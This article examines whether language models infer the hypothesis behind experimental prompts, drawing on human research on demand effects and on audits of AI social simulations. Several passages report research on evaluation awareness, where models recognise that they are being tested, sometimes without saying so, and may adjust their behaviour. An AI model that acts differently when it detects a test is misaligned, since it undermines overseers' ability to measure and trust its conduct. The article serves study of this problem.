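# How accurately language models infer the hypothesis behind an experimental prompt

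## What it means for a model to infer a study's hypothesis

Hypothesis inference means working out, from a study's materials, what the study tests and what result the researcher expects. This matters for language models because psychologists, economists and AI safety researchers now experiment on them much as they would on people, by describing a situation in writing, asking for a response and recording it. A typical prompt, taken from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), is "All ten of your peers have chosen Option A; what is your choice?" The paper is an audit of 576 social simulations, studies in which language models, usually several interacting, play people to imitate human behaviour.

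A careful reader can guess the hypothesis from that one sentence. It doesn't describe the options, so the writer probably doesn't want to know which is better. It gives only what other people did, and ten out of ten is suspiciously neat. A reader who has taken a psychology course will probably think of Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s seated participants among actors who all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. That reader will guess that the study is about conformity and that the experimenter expects many A's. If the reader then picks A because of that guess, the experimenter will wrongly attribute the choice to peer pressure.

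### Demand characteristics and demand effects

The term "demand characteristics" comes from the American psychiatrist Martin Orne. His *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) uses it for all the cues that convey a hypothesis to a participant, including campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. The procedure can be a cue because people who take the same test twice with a treatment in between will realise that somebody expects a change.

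Demand characteristics are cues in a study that suggest what it is testing or what response the experimenter wants. A demand effect is a change in a participant's response caused by those cues rather than by the treatment. Corneille and Lush make the same distinction in *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article*. It matters because a study can contain many cues that no participant acts on.

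Orne thought volunteers acted on cues to a study's hypothesis because they wanted the study to succeed and to be a "good subject". His pilot work showed how long they would continue a tedious task. Participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and after five and a half hours one experimenter gave up waiting for them to stop. When the instructions told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another, they continued for hours and afterwards said it must have been an endurance test. Orne had three or four people per group and called the work highly informal.

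An experiment by Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe isolates a demand effect more cleanly. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group first went through the preliminaries for a sensory deprivation study, including release forms and a red panic button. The other ten people were told they were controls and got no button. The isolation was identical, yet 13 of 14 measures differed between the groups in the predicted direction, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% level.

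Orne's evidence is mixed on whether participants must be aware of the hypothesis for it to affect their behavior. In an earlier study of hypnosis, he found the effect only among subjects who could state what the experimenter wanted. But his interviews persuaded him that the response was largely non-conscious, and he suspected that the strongest cues convey the purpose without being obvious. A participant who sees exactly what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they push the result the other way.

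A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next and writes by adding one piece after another. Developers first fit it to an enormous body of writing, including accounts of Asch's experiments. They then give it instruction training, which uses requests paired with good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the page. Orne's participants were mostly students with a regard for science, but instruction training could make a model accommodating without any wish to help science. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Researchers can search it for remarks about the study, though it may not record everything that shaped the answer.

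### Five things a model might infer

"The model knew what the study was about" can mean at least five things. An experiment on herd behaviour that the PIMMUR auditors re-ran shows how some of these can be true while others are false. Its prompt, much like the ten-peers prompt, gives a multiple-choice question and other agents' answers. The researchers count how often a model abandons the answer it favoured beforehand. Suppose they predict that it will often switch, and would think better of a model that didn't.

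| What there is to infer | Correct answer | What a mistaken model might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| That this is a study | It is a study | It is a study |
| What kind of study | Conformity | Conformity |
| Which behaviour the researchers measure | Whether the model switches to the group's answer | How well the model argues for its choice |
| Which result they expect (the expected outcome) | It often switches | It holds out, because current models are hard to sway |
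| Which conduct they would judge good (the approved conduct) | Holding to its own answer | Going along with colleagues |

This model gets the first two rows right and everything else wrong. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, requires getting only the first row right. Corneille and Lush would call this model "hypothesis-mistaken", as opposed to hypothesis-aware or hypothesis-free (holding no hypothesis). They treat motivation separately, since a participant who knows the hypothesis may comply with it or react against it.

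The mistaken model's behavior depends on which of its errors it acts on. If it tries to confirm the result it thinks the researchers predict, it holds out and produces evidence against their hypothesis. If it tries to behave well, it chooses A, as the researchers predicted, even though it thought they predicted the opposite.

In many safety tests, the behaviour a researcher expects also differs from the behaviour they would approve of, since they may predict that a model will misbehave but would be glad to see it behave well. Studies that score a model as "knowing the purpose" without recording which of the two it identified therefore have ambiguous data.

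### How researchers score a guess

An elicited guess is the answer a model gives when asked for a study's purpose. A spontaneous mention is an unprompted remark, made while doing the task, about being tested or about the test's purpose. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025) reports both for a single model. Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming, monitored the model's reasoning for mentions of an artificial scenario or an alignment test. Separately, it showed the model a transcript of a real evaluation and asked for its best guess at the purpose.

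Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, treat answers to direct questions as an upper bound on evaluation awareness and spontaneous mentions as a lower bound. They reason that a model that cannot tell a test from ordinary use when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The upper bound holds only if the question does not suggest to the model that it is being tested and the model answers honestly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the honesty assumption.

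Asking human participants whether they guessed a study's hypothesis can also be unreliable. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants know that seeing through a study may disqualify them and experimenters don't want to lose data, so neither presses the matter. Corneille and Lush cite an experiment in which no participant admitted afterwards to knowing a hypothesis that the experimenters had stated at the start.

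A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had another model grade responses from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test), choosing the lower grade when in doubt. They compared the grades with a signal from the tested models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Across six models, the rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 in either direction. So a model may register the difference between a test and a conversation without writing anything about it. However, the signal was fairly crude. It came from 16 pairs of prompts contrasting a "real user" with an "AI evaluator", and in four of the six models its peak correlation with the grades was below that of a random direction in the activations.

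For elicited guesses, a great deal depends on the form of the question. Asked to choose between "test" and "ordinary use", a model that guesses at random is right half the time, and one that calls everything a test gets every test right. Researchers therefore mix in ordinary conversations. Li and colleagues put up to five such questions to a model about each transcript and use the share of "evaluation" answers as the transcript's score:

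P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment". Li and colleagues then compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUROC partly protects against leading questions, because it doesn't change if the word "evaluation" raises all scores equally. But the bias remains if the word raises the scores of ambiguous conversations more than those of obvious tests, as they concede.

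Small changes in a question's wording can reverse a model's answer. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of workplace tasks. The model almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction (scores of 0.00 to 0.05), but usually did when asked about the interaction's origin (above 0.89). They also found that questions chosen to suit one model understated other models' awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC. A model may therefore score low only because the researchers asked the wrong question.

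A model can rarely guess the correct answer to an open question such as "What is this study about?", but someone must decide which answers count as correct. In the PIMMUR audit, a correct answer names the social phenomenon and accurately describes its mechanism. Three language models grade the answers, and the auditors count a study as recognised when at least three of the six tested models identify its intent.

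The audit's wording makes the model's task easier than a participant's. The auditors show a model the study's instructions, tell it to forget them, and ask it to infer the user's intention and say whether the design replicates a social experiment. Finally, they ask for the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". This wording reveals that there is a study, that the model is its subject, and that the study concerns a social phenomenon. The model only has to name the phenomenon, and the name for the ten-peers prompt is in any introductory textbook.

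The question also leaves out the expected outcome, although the audit's description of its method lists it among the things models had to infer. This may not matter much for a classic experiment, since the word "conformity" nearly states the usual result. But if a study predicts unusually little conformity, a model could correctly name and explain the phenomenon and still get the prediction backwards.

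Orne advised starting with "What do you think that the experiment is about?", pressing anyone who claimed not to know, and asking specific questions only much later. Corneille and Lush also describe the difficulty of asking questions precise enough to detect what participants know without teaching it to them.

People may also work out a study's purpose only afterwards, from their own behaviour. To avoid this, Orne showed the materials to people who never performed the task and asked them what his hypothesis would be. This is easy to do with language models, because a researcher can ask the question in a fresh conversation, and the PIMMUR procedure comes close to it. But a model's guess when asked to analyse a prompt doesn't show that it forms the same guess when it is only asked to choose an option.

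### The argument in three steps

Critics of experiments on language models suspect that a model may behave as predicted because the prompt gives the prediction away. One reply is that models are too poor at guessing purposes for this to happen:

1. A participant can fulfil an experimenter's expectation only if it knows what the expectation is.
2. Language models often do not know what the experimenter expects.
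3. Therefore, language models do not fulfil experimenters' expectations.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The "often" in premise 2 supports at most an "often" in the conclusion, since a model could misread most safety tests yet infer the hypothesis in every copy of Asch's conformity experiment. "Fulfil" is also ambiguous. If it only means behaving as predicted, premise 1 is false, because a model that tends to repeat the majority answer would choose A without inferring any hypothesis. That tendency may be what the study set out to measure. Premise 1 is a serious claim only if "fulfil" refers to a demand effect. It then means that cues cannot move a response towards the expected outcome unless the participant has identified that outcome.

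Evidence relevant to premise 2 includes models' attempts to name experiments, state what safety tests are for and predict results from a study's materials. Only identifying the expected outcome counts as direct evidence, because a model may recognise a test, or name its genre, without identifying what the experimenter expects. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them, provide indirect evidence. They indicate whether a model has the skill that inferring a hypothesis would use.

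Premise 1 needs evidence about behaviour. Some experiments keep participants ignorant of the design or hypothesis (blinding), and others reveal the purpose, including trials that disclose the hypothesis to randomly chosen people. On their own, these comparisons show whether knowledge is enough to change a response, but not whether it is necessary, which is the claim in premise 1. A direct counterexample would be a participant that has not identified the expected outcome but whose response still shifts towards it with the cues. This could happen, for example, through narrative completion, in which a model continues a text as its genre and details make likely, without forming a view of its author's purpose.

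Studies of how models behave when they suspect a safety test bear on whether a model acts on what it recognises. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities that varied independently. If that is right, a model's score for spotting tests is a poor guide to whether spotting one will change its behaviour.

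## Human participants who know the hypothesis

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have run large experiments in which they tell randomly chosen participants what a study is testing and compare their answers with everyone else's. Usually the answers hardly differ. This may be because people don't adjust their behaviour to suit a researcher, or because many of them skim the instructions. If skimming is the reason, the result may not apply to language models, which process every word of a prompt.

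### Three steps from a cue to a changed response

Corneille and Lush separate awareness of the hypothesis, motivation to comply with it, and the strategy a participant uses to comply.

Under one definition, people are hypothesis-aware if their expectations match the hypothesis, whether or not they think the experimenter shares those expectations. Someone who believes that coffee sharpens concentration is therefore hypothesis-aware in a caffeine study, even if they never wonder what the researcher expects. This definition is broader than hypothesis inference, because the expectation need not come from the study's materials.

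Compliant participants want to confirm the hypothesis they have in mind, while reactant participants want to defy it, perhaps to assert their independence. A reactant participant who has the hypothesis backwards may end up supporting the actual one. Nichols and Maner found in *The good-subject effect* (2008) that participants tended to confirm the hypothesis, but that this depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter.

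The strategies are faking, imagining and what Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. A faker reports liking something more than they do, or bites their tongue to raise their skin conductance. Someone who uses imagination creates the experience on purpose, so their report is sincere. In phenomenological control, people also create a real experience but don't realise they are doing so. In one study Corneille and Lush cite, participants had to say whether distilled water contained salt. It never did, but about 30% said afterwards that they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

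A demand effect occurs only if participants notice the hypothesis, want to support it and know which answer would do so. Suppose a survey states that the researchers expect respondents to be harsher on welfare recipients who seem lazy. One respondent skips the sentence, another reads it but doesn't care, and a third wants to help but can't tell which answer would. All three answer as they would have anyway, so the researchers can't tell from the answers why there was no demand effect.

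### Disclosing the hypothesis to survey respondents

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs from political science and economics with over 12,000 online respondents:

- **Framing.** Respondents read about a white supremacist group that wants to hold a rally. Stressing free speech should make them more willing to allow it.
- **Partisan news.** They choose between two articles and should prefer the one from an outlet friendly to their party.
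- **Democratic peace.** They consider an attack on a country that is developing nuclear weapons and should support it less if the country is a democracy.
- **Welfare.** They read about a welfare recipient and should favour tighter rules if he is lazy rather than unlucky.
- **Résumé.** They assess a job applicant and should be less willing to interview one with a stereotypically African American name.

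All the original effects reappeared except the one in the résumé experiment.

Before each task, Mummolo and Peterson told some respondents nothing about its purpose, gave others a hint about the topic, and told others the hypothesis explicitly. In some versions, they told one group to expect a particular effect and another group to expect the opposite, with a plausible reason for each. They did this because people who already prefer politically friendly news would confirm the usual hypothesis without any demand effect. In another condition, they stated the hypothesis and offered a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported it.

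Their measure is a difference in differences. If Y is the average response, the change due to disclosure is:

D = (Y with disclosure, treatment − Y with disclosure, control) − (Y without disclosure, treatment − Y without disclosure, control)

A positive D means that disclosure enlarged the predicted effect. If disclosure raises everyone's answers equally, D is zero, because the increase cancels out.

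Mummolo and Peterson's *Online Appendix for “Demand Effects in Survey Experiments”* lists the treatment effect in every condition. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for the experiments with a bonus. Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and Qualtrics is a survey company whose respondents were more representative of the public.

| Experiment | Respondents | No information | Hypothesis stated | Hypothesis stated, plus $0.25 |
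|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic peace | Mechanical Turk | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Welfare | Mechanical Turk | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Partisan news | Qualtrics | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Framing | Qualtrics | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Democratic peace | Qualtrics | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Welfare | Qualtrics | 46 | 44 | 49 |

Telling participants the hypothesis barely changed the results. Among Mechanical Turk workers, adding a bonus produced a large demand effect in the democratic peace experiment and a borderline one in the welfare experiment. At least some of these workers could therefore produce the expected result when paid to. The bonus had no clear effect on Qualtrics respondents.

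### Whether the respondents took the information in

After each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson asked respondents to pick its hypothesis from a list of six or seven. When the hypothesis hadn't been disclosed, 33% picked correctly on average, but some of them will have guessed. If everyone who didn't know had chosen at random from six options, a 33% success rate would mean that about 20% knew the hypothesis.

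Disclosing the hypothesis to participants raised the share who could identify it by less than one might expect, and many still couldn't identify it minutes after seeing it. In the framing experiment on Mechanical Turk, a hint raised the share by 6 percentage points and an explicit statement raised it by 14. In the first partisan news experiment, the gains were 5 and 19 points.

The researcher Gaurav Sood argues in a comment published in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* that this inattention probably explains the result. He puts most of the gains among Qualtrics respondents between 0 and 10 points. People who don't know the hypothesis can't act on it, even for a bonus, so the experiments may mainly show inattention to online surveys.

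Some invented numbers show how much this could hide. Suppose disclosure informs an extra 10% of respondents, and each of them shifts by 0.2 standard deviations towards the expected outcome. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely responses spread around their average.) The average across everyone then moves by only:

0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 standard deviations

A researcher would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. With 1,000 in each, the difference would be hard to distinguish from random variation, even though everyone who learned the hypothesis had acted on it.

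Pooling all their experiments, Mummolo and Peterson estimate that the demand conditions changed the treatment effect by −2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, so an increase of about 2 points is just compatible with the data. If disclosure informed an extra 10% of respondents and affected nobody else, the treatment effect among those people could have risen by about 20 points, which is roughly as large as the average effect without disclosure.

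One result doesn't fit Sood's explanation. In the first partisan news experiment, the explicit statement raised correct guesses by 19 points, but the preference for friendly outlets fell from 20 points to 7. It should have grown if the newly informed respondents were trying to help the researchers. The fall may have been chance, since Mummolo and Peterson didn't find it when they repeated the experiment.

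Mummolo and Peterson also looked at respondents who had guessed a hypothesis unaided. Among the many who took part in two experiments, the treatment effect in the second was 6 percentage points larger for those who had guessed the first hypothesis correctly than for those who had guessed wrong. The standard error was 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. They calculate that even if it was a real demand effect, it would inflate the average treatment effect only from about 18 points to 21. But guessing one hypothesis was a poor predictor of guessing another, with a correlation of 0.14 or less for five of the six pairs of experiments. Many of the correct guessers were probably unaware of the second experiment's hypothesis, so this comparison also understates the effect of awareness.

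Sood accepts that it is reasonable to ask whether a clear but easily missed cue matters in an ordinary survey. The average over all respondents is the right figure for that question, because ordinary surveys also include inattentive people, but it should not be used to judge whether people who know a hypothesis act on it.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling participants the hypothesis changes how they respond. They recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and told a random selection of them the hypothesis. One experiment used a dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. The others used a moral dilemma and an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. Disclosure significantly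 changed what participants thought the hypothesis was, but it had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

This is a good reply to the objection that participants ignored the hypothesis they were told, but it doesn't rule out small demand effects. A statistically significant change in belief can be small. If the sample was split evenly across three experiments with two groups each, each group had about 375 people, enough to reliably detect an average shift of about 0.2 standard deviations but not much less. If disclosure changed the beliefs of half the participants, their responses would have had to shift by about 0.4 standard deviations for the effect to be reliably detected.

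### Asking people to move in a stated direction

Economists have mostly tried to bound the size of demand effects. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) does this by deliberately creating demand and measuring how much participants' behavior changes.

In their model, a participant has a natural action, the one they would choose if no experimenter were involved. They adjust it based on how much they care about pleasing the experimenter and whether they believe a higher or a lower action would benefit the experimenter. They make no adjustment if they don't care about pleasing the experimenter or think the two directions are equally likely. But a participant who only leans towards one direction may adjust a little, so people can respond to the expected outcome without having identified it with any confidence.

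The earlier version, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, sets out what such adjustments do to a treatment effect:

measured effect = true effect + demand shift in the treatment group − demand shift in the control group

Shifts that are equal in both conditions cancel, but unequal shifts can create an effect where none exists, as in their example of a dictator game with $10 to divide. The participant would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. If the recipient knows, the participant suspects that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. If the recipient doesn't know, the participant suspects that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experimenter therefore measures a $5 difference when the true difference is zero.

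De Quidt and colleagues bound the natural action by pushing some participants to work more and others to work less. In the strong version, they tell participants "you will do us a favor if you work more than you normally would" (or "less"). In the weak version, they say only that they expect people who see these instructions to work more, or less, than usual. If the hidden pressure in an ordinary experiment is no stronger than these pushes, the natural action lies between the two groups' averages.

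The method also requires that most people don't respond to a push by doing the opposite. De Quidt and colleagues measured the same people before and after a push and found that only about 5% moved in the opposite direction. They had about 19,000 participants in total and used 11 standard tasks, including dictator games, trust games and a test of effort.

The 2017 version reports that the strong pushes, in which researchers asked for a favour, separated the groups by 0.25 standard deviations in a paid effort task and by as much as 1 in one role of a trust game. The weak pushes, in which researchers stated an expectation, separated them by about 0.1 to 0.3. The published article gives average bounds of 0.13 standard deviations and concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest. That average is within the range for the weak pushes and below the range for the strong ones, so it probably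 describes the effect of the weak pushes only.

One likely reason that people changed their responses here, when Mummolo and Peterson's respondents didn't, is that de Quidt and colleagues told each participant which way to go. A respondent who learns that "highlighting freedom of speech" should make people more tolerant has a harder task, because they must work out whether the article they read is the one that highlights it and what someone who read the other article would say. To help the researcher, they need to know the design as well as the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson make a similar point about survey experiments in general, in which each respondent normally sees only one version.

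Asking participants to shift their answers in a stated direction doesn't always work either. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imagined an ill-intentioned experimenter who asks participants, as a favour, to shift their answers in whichever direction would spoil a known result. They studied 236 undergraduates, 156 of whom received a request. One task asked how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a $10 prize. People usually overpay for a small chance of winning and underpay for a large one. When asked to go lower, participants still offered about $1.74 for a ticket worth $1 on average. When asked to go higher, they offered about $6.11 for one worth $9, slightly less than the $6.33 average across all groups. Inattention is a less likely explanation because participants heard the request read aloud and saw it in red on the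 decision screen.

Winichakul and colleagues found that the requests never removed or reversed an expected directional effect, either in the laboratory or in samples from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. However, the requests produced false positives in the larger online samples when there was no true difference. So demand is most likely to mislead researchers when the true effect is tiny and the sample is large enough to detect a small distortion.

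### How much the effect varies

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers manipulated explicit cues to the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), where g is the difference between groups in standard deviations. Knowing the hypothesis therefore seems to affect responses on average, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the null results above.

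The effect varies widely between studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about a quarter are negative, meaning the cue pushes people away from the hypothesis, and about a fifth exceed 0.5.

A researcher therefore can't correct for demand by subtracting 0.21 from every result. The cues might create a false effect in one study and hide a real one in another. The three steps in Corneille and Lush's framework could explain some of this variation, since studies differ in how many participants notice the cue, how they feel about the researcher and how easily they can comply. But the variation alone doesn't show which step causes it, and the meta-analysis calls for further research on the mechanisms.

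Mummolo and Peterson tested five designs, and Woodley and colleagues tested three. The effects were small or absent in all eight, but other designs could still produce large ones, particularly if all eight used online respondents who have little contact with the researcher.

### Whether people must be able to state the hypothesis

None of these experiments shows whether people must know the hypothesis for cues to influence them. *The nature of hypnosis* (Orne, 1959) provides some of the oldest evidence on that question.

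Orne repeated a study by Ashley, Harper and Runyon, who had told hypnotised people that they were poor or rich and asked them to judge the size of coins. The coins seemed larger to people in the "poor" state. Ashley and colleagues concluded that the participants' psychological state had altered their perception. They assumed that a suggestion of amnesia between the states would stop participants from noticing that they were repeating the task.

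Orne ran a pilot with four people and questioned them carefully afterwards. All four correctly described its purpose and hypothesis, but two vehemently denied that this knowledge had influenced them.

Orne's main experiment had seven hypnotised participants and eleven whom a colleague had asked to fake hypnosis. Orne ran the sessions without knowing who was faking. Both groups judged the coins to be largest in the "poor" condition and smallest in the "rich" condition. Hypnosis could not have changed how the fakers saw the coins, so cues and a willingness to play the part were enough to produce the result.

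Orne also predicted that people who didn't perceive the demand would not show the effect. To test this, two judges who hadn't seen the coin data read the interview transcripts and rated what each person thought the hypothesis was. Orne wrote in 1962, apparently about this experiment, that only subjects who could state what the experimenter wanted had shown the effect.

If so, this fits the claim that knowledge is necessary, but the support is weak because there were only 18 people and their answers varied a good deal. The interview also came after the task. Orne recognised that questioning might lead people to a hypothesis they hadn't had earlier, but their own behaviour could do the same. Someone who remembers judging the coins larger when "poor" has an excellent clue to what the study was about, which someone who judged them all alike lacks. The behaviour could therefore have produced the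 knowledge, rather than the knowledge producing the behaviour.

The same problem appears in research on evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like a nonsense syllable after seeing it paired with pleasant words. Corneille and Lush describe an early study in which Insko and Oakes found that noticing the pairings mattered but awareness of the study's purpose did not. Page then used a 17-item questionnaire and found the effect only in people who were aware of both. Staats replied that such a thorough questionnaire practically required participants to claim they had worked out the study's purpose.

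Another experiment in Orne's 1959 paper suggests the opposite. Orne arranged lectures on hypnosis for two matched classes, and one class saw a demonstration which falsely suggested that a hypnotised person's dominant hand goes rigid while the other stays limp. When volunteers from both classes were later hypnotised, five of the nine who had seen the demonstration showed this pattern, and none of the other nine did. The hypnotist didn't know which lecture a volunteer had attended or which hand was dominant, so he couldn't have revealed the expected response.

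People can apparently meet an experimenter's expectation by playing a familiar role. The five volunteers did what Orne predicted, but they needed only a belief about how hypnotised people behave, and didn't have to work out that he was studying the influence of a lecture. They were probably hypothesis-aware in Corneille and Lush's broad sense, since they expected the same behaviour as Orne, but they may not have known what he was testing or what he hoped to find.

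### What may carry over to language models

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence on people and conclude that the potential impact is limited. They think good design is normally sufficient and recommend bounding when doubts remain. Their message has been stable, since the same three made it in nearly identical words in a handbook chapter, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), *Experimenter Demand Effects*. It isn't a wholly independent verdict, because de Quidt helped to develop the bounding method and Vesterlund and Wilson worked on the experiment with the ill-intentioned experimenter.

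The conclusion also depends on how economists usually run experiments. Winichakul and colleagues cite a survey by the same three reviewers, which found that most published experiments use abstract wording, show each participant only one version and pay participants for real decisions. A prompt that says ten out of ten peers chose Option A disguises its purpose much less, and the model has no money at stake.

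If demand effects in human surveys are small mainly because few respondents take in the sentence that states the hypothesis, the surveys give no reason to expect small effects in language models. A model computes its answer from the whole prompt, so that sentence is always among its inputs, though it may have little influence on the output.

Motives are harder to compare between people and models. A model trained to follow instructions may treat a stated expectation as a request, or its training may favour the approved conduct over the expected outcome. The gap between the weak and strong pushes is a reason for caution, because when a model grants a researcher's request for a favour, the result mostly measures obedience. Stating an expectation is closer to the demand effect that critics of these experiments mean, and researchers can test it directly by disclosing the hypothesis to the model.

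Participants who know the hypothesis may still not know how to comply with it, and the same is probably true of language models. A model that sees one version of a prompt, like a respondent who sees one version of an article, may infer the hypothesis and still be unable to tell whether it is in the treatment or the control condition. But a model that recognises a famous experiment may be able to recall the whole design from published accounts.

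A sample of 12,000 people also includes attentive, indifferent and contrary participants, whose responses partly offset one another when averaged. But 12,000 runs of one model all sample the same system, so a tendency to follow a cue could affect every run in the same direction. More runs would give a more precise estimate of that bias but would not reduce it.

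## Asking models to name the experiment

A language model that recognises a famous experiment may also recall its usual result, so researchers can hardly hide that result from it. The largest attempt to measure recognition is in the September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles*, in which six recent models correctly identified what a social simulation was studying in 65.2% of cases. The rate depends heavily on the kind of study, and recognising a study's topic is quite different from knowing its hypothesis.

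### How often models recognise a social simulation

The auditors searched four databases for simulations published between December 2022 and May 2026. They kept 350 of 2,575 records and found 576 studies in them. They checked each study against six requirements, abbreviated PIMMUR. The U stands for Unawareness, meaning the agents (the models that play people) should not know the hypothesis, the design or how the researchers will evaluate them.

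To test for unawareness, the auditors asked six models their recognition question and had three models judge the answers. Many papers had released only some or none of their prompts, and the auditors left those studies out of the percentages. They don't state how many studies remained, but their figures fit 475, or 2,850 answers.

Gemini-3.7-Flash had the highest recognition rate, at 72.0%, followed by Kimi-K3 (70.9%), GPT-5.6-Terra (64.2%), Qwen3.8 (62.7%), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (60.6%) and Claude-Sonnet-5 (60.4%). In 62.3% of the studies, at least three of the six models recognized the purpose, which was the auditors' threshold for counting it as recognizable.

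The auditors publish the percentage of studies that each model failed to recognise, so the recognition rates given here are 100 minus those figures. The average rate across the six models is 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas, 70% for studies of opinion and information, 57% for interpersonal and group processes, and 56% for large-scale collective behaviour. The lowest average is 48%, for social cognition, which covers cognitive biases, stereotypes and individual psychological tests. Rates vary even more among narrower categories. The table shows some of these, with the number of prompts that the percentages imply.

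| What the simulation studies | Prompts | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, dictator and other bargaining games | 14 | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 19 | 91% |
| Hidden-role games such as Werewolf | 15 | 91% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 32 | 84% |
| Coordination games | 5 | 63% |
| Collaboration and division of labour | 18 | 47% |
| Group deliberation and voting | 17 | 44% |
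| Open-ended agent societies | 8 | 25% |
| Crowd movement | 4 | 8% |

The lowest rates rest on very little data. The 8% for crowd movement comes from two correct answers out of 24, and adding a fifth prompt that every model answered correctly would have raised it to 27%. The 95% for bargaining games is more reliable because it comes from 80 correct answers out of 84, but many of the 14 prompts probably describe the same few games, so a model that can identify those games will answer nearly every prompt correctly.

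### Recall, inference and plain reading

A model can name the right hypothesis by recalling a published experiment that resembles the prompt. It can also infer the hypothesis from the prompt's details, as a careful reader who had never heard of Asch could do with the ten-peers prompt. Only inference would help with a study unlike anything in the model's training data.

Some prompts give the hypothesis away. In one audited simulation of fake news, the researchers told the agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias (a preference for information that fits their existing beliefs) and that the agents should do the same. The auditors had the six models check every prompt for instructions that steer agents towards the expected result, and the models flagged 50.6% of prompts. However, steering doesn't explain the pattern in the table, because the models flagged 45% of the bargaining prompts,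 which they recognised most often, and 69% of the collaboration prompts, which they recognised less than half the time.

The auditors attribute the high rate for strategic games to recall, since most of these games are classic scenarios. This is plausible. In an ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Articles have described the game in much the same words for decades, and a prompt for it is hard to write without them.

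But strategic games also make inference easier, because the prompt usually contains the whole situation, including the payoffs and the choice that the researchers will measure. Crowd simulations differ because they study patterns that appear only when many agents act. The audit's examples include queues in a food court, crime hotspots and segregation by income. A prompt might describe an office worker and ask where she will have lunch, without revealing that the researchers will count the people in each queue. A model could fail here because no famous experiment resembles the prompt or because the prompt lacks the necessary clues, and the recognition rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

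A game's fame isn't enough for models to infer the hypothesis. In the audit, the models were right only 54% of the time on the four prompts with purely competitive games, which included Texas hold'em poker and tic-tac-toe. The models could surely recognize the games, but the researchers were using them to study things like bluffing and strategic depth, which can't be inferred from a game's name.

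The auditors' scoring rule favours recall, because a correct answer must name the phenomenon. One audited simulation, for example, told an agent its opinions of two individuals and what one of them thought of the other, then asked whether its opinion of that individual would change. A reader with no training in psychology could infer that the study is about taking sides between friends and enemies. But they would only know to call it "balance theory" if they had read about the psychologist Fritz Heider's account of which sets of friendships and enmities are stable. A strict judge would fail a reader who worked out the purpose but didn't know the term.

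A cleaner test could use models whose training text predates the experiments. The auditors mention several models trained only on historical text, including Talkie-13B, a "vintage" model from 1930, and suggest using them in simulations to rule out recall. Such models could also help measure inference. If a model whose training text ends before the 1950s explained the ten-peers prompt correctly, it would have inferred the purpose, since its training text couldn't include Asch's conformity experiments. A failure would be harder to interpret. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the name of the Qwen model in the audit indicates 2.4 trillion, so Talkie may fail because it understands prompts poorly.

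Recall and inference can also lead a model to expect different results. A model that recalls the ultimatum game will probably recall that people often reject low offers, but the researchers may predict that language models will accept them. A model that reasons from the prompt's wording might notice that the prediction differs from the known result.

A remembered result could influence a model's choice even if the model makes no inference about what the researchers want. If the researchers happen to predict the same result, the model is hypothesis-aware in Corneille and Lush's broad sense.

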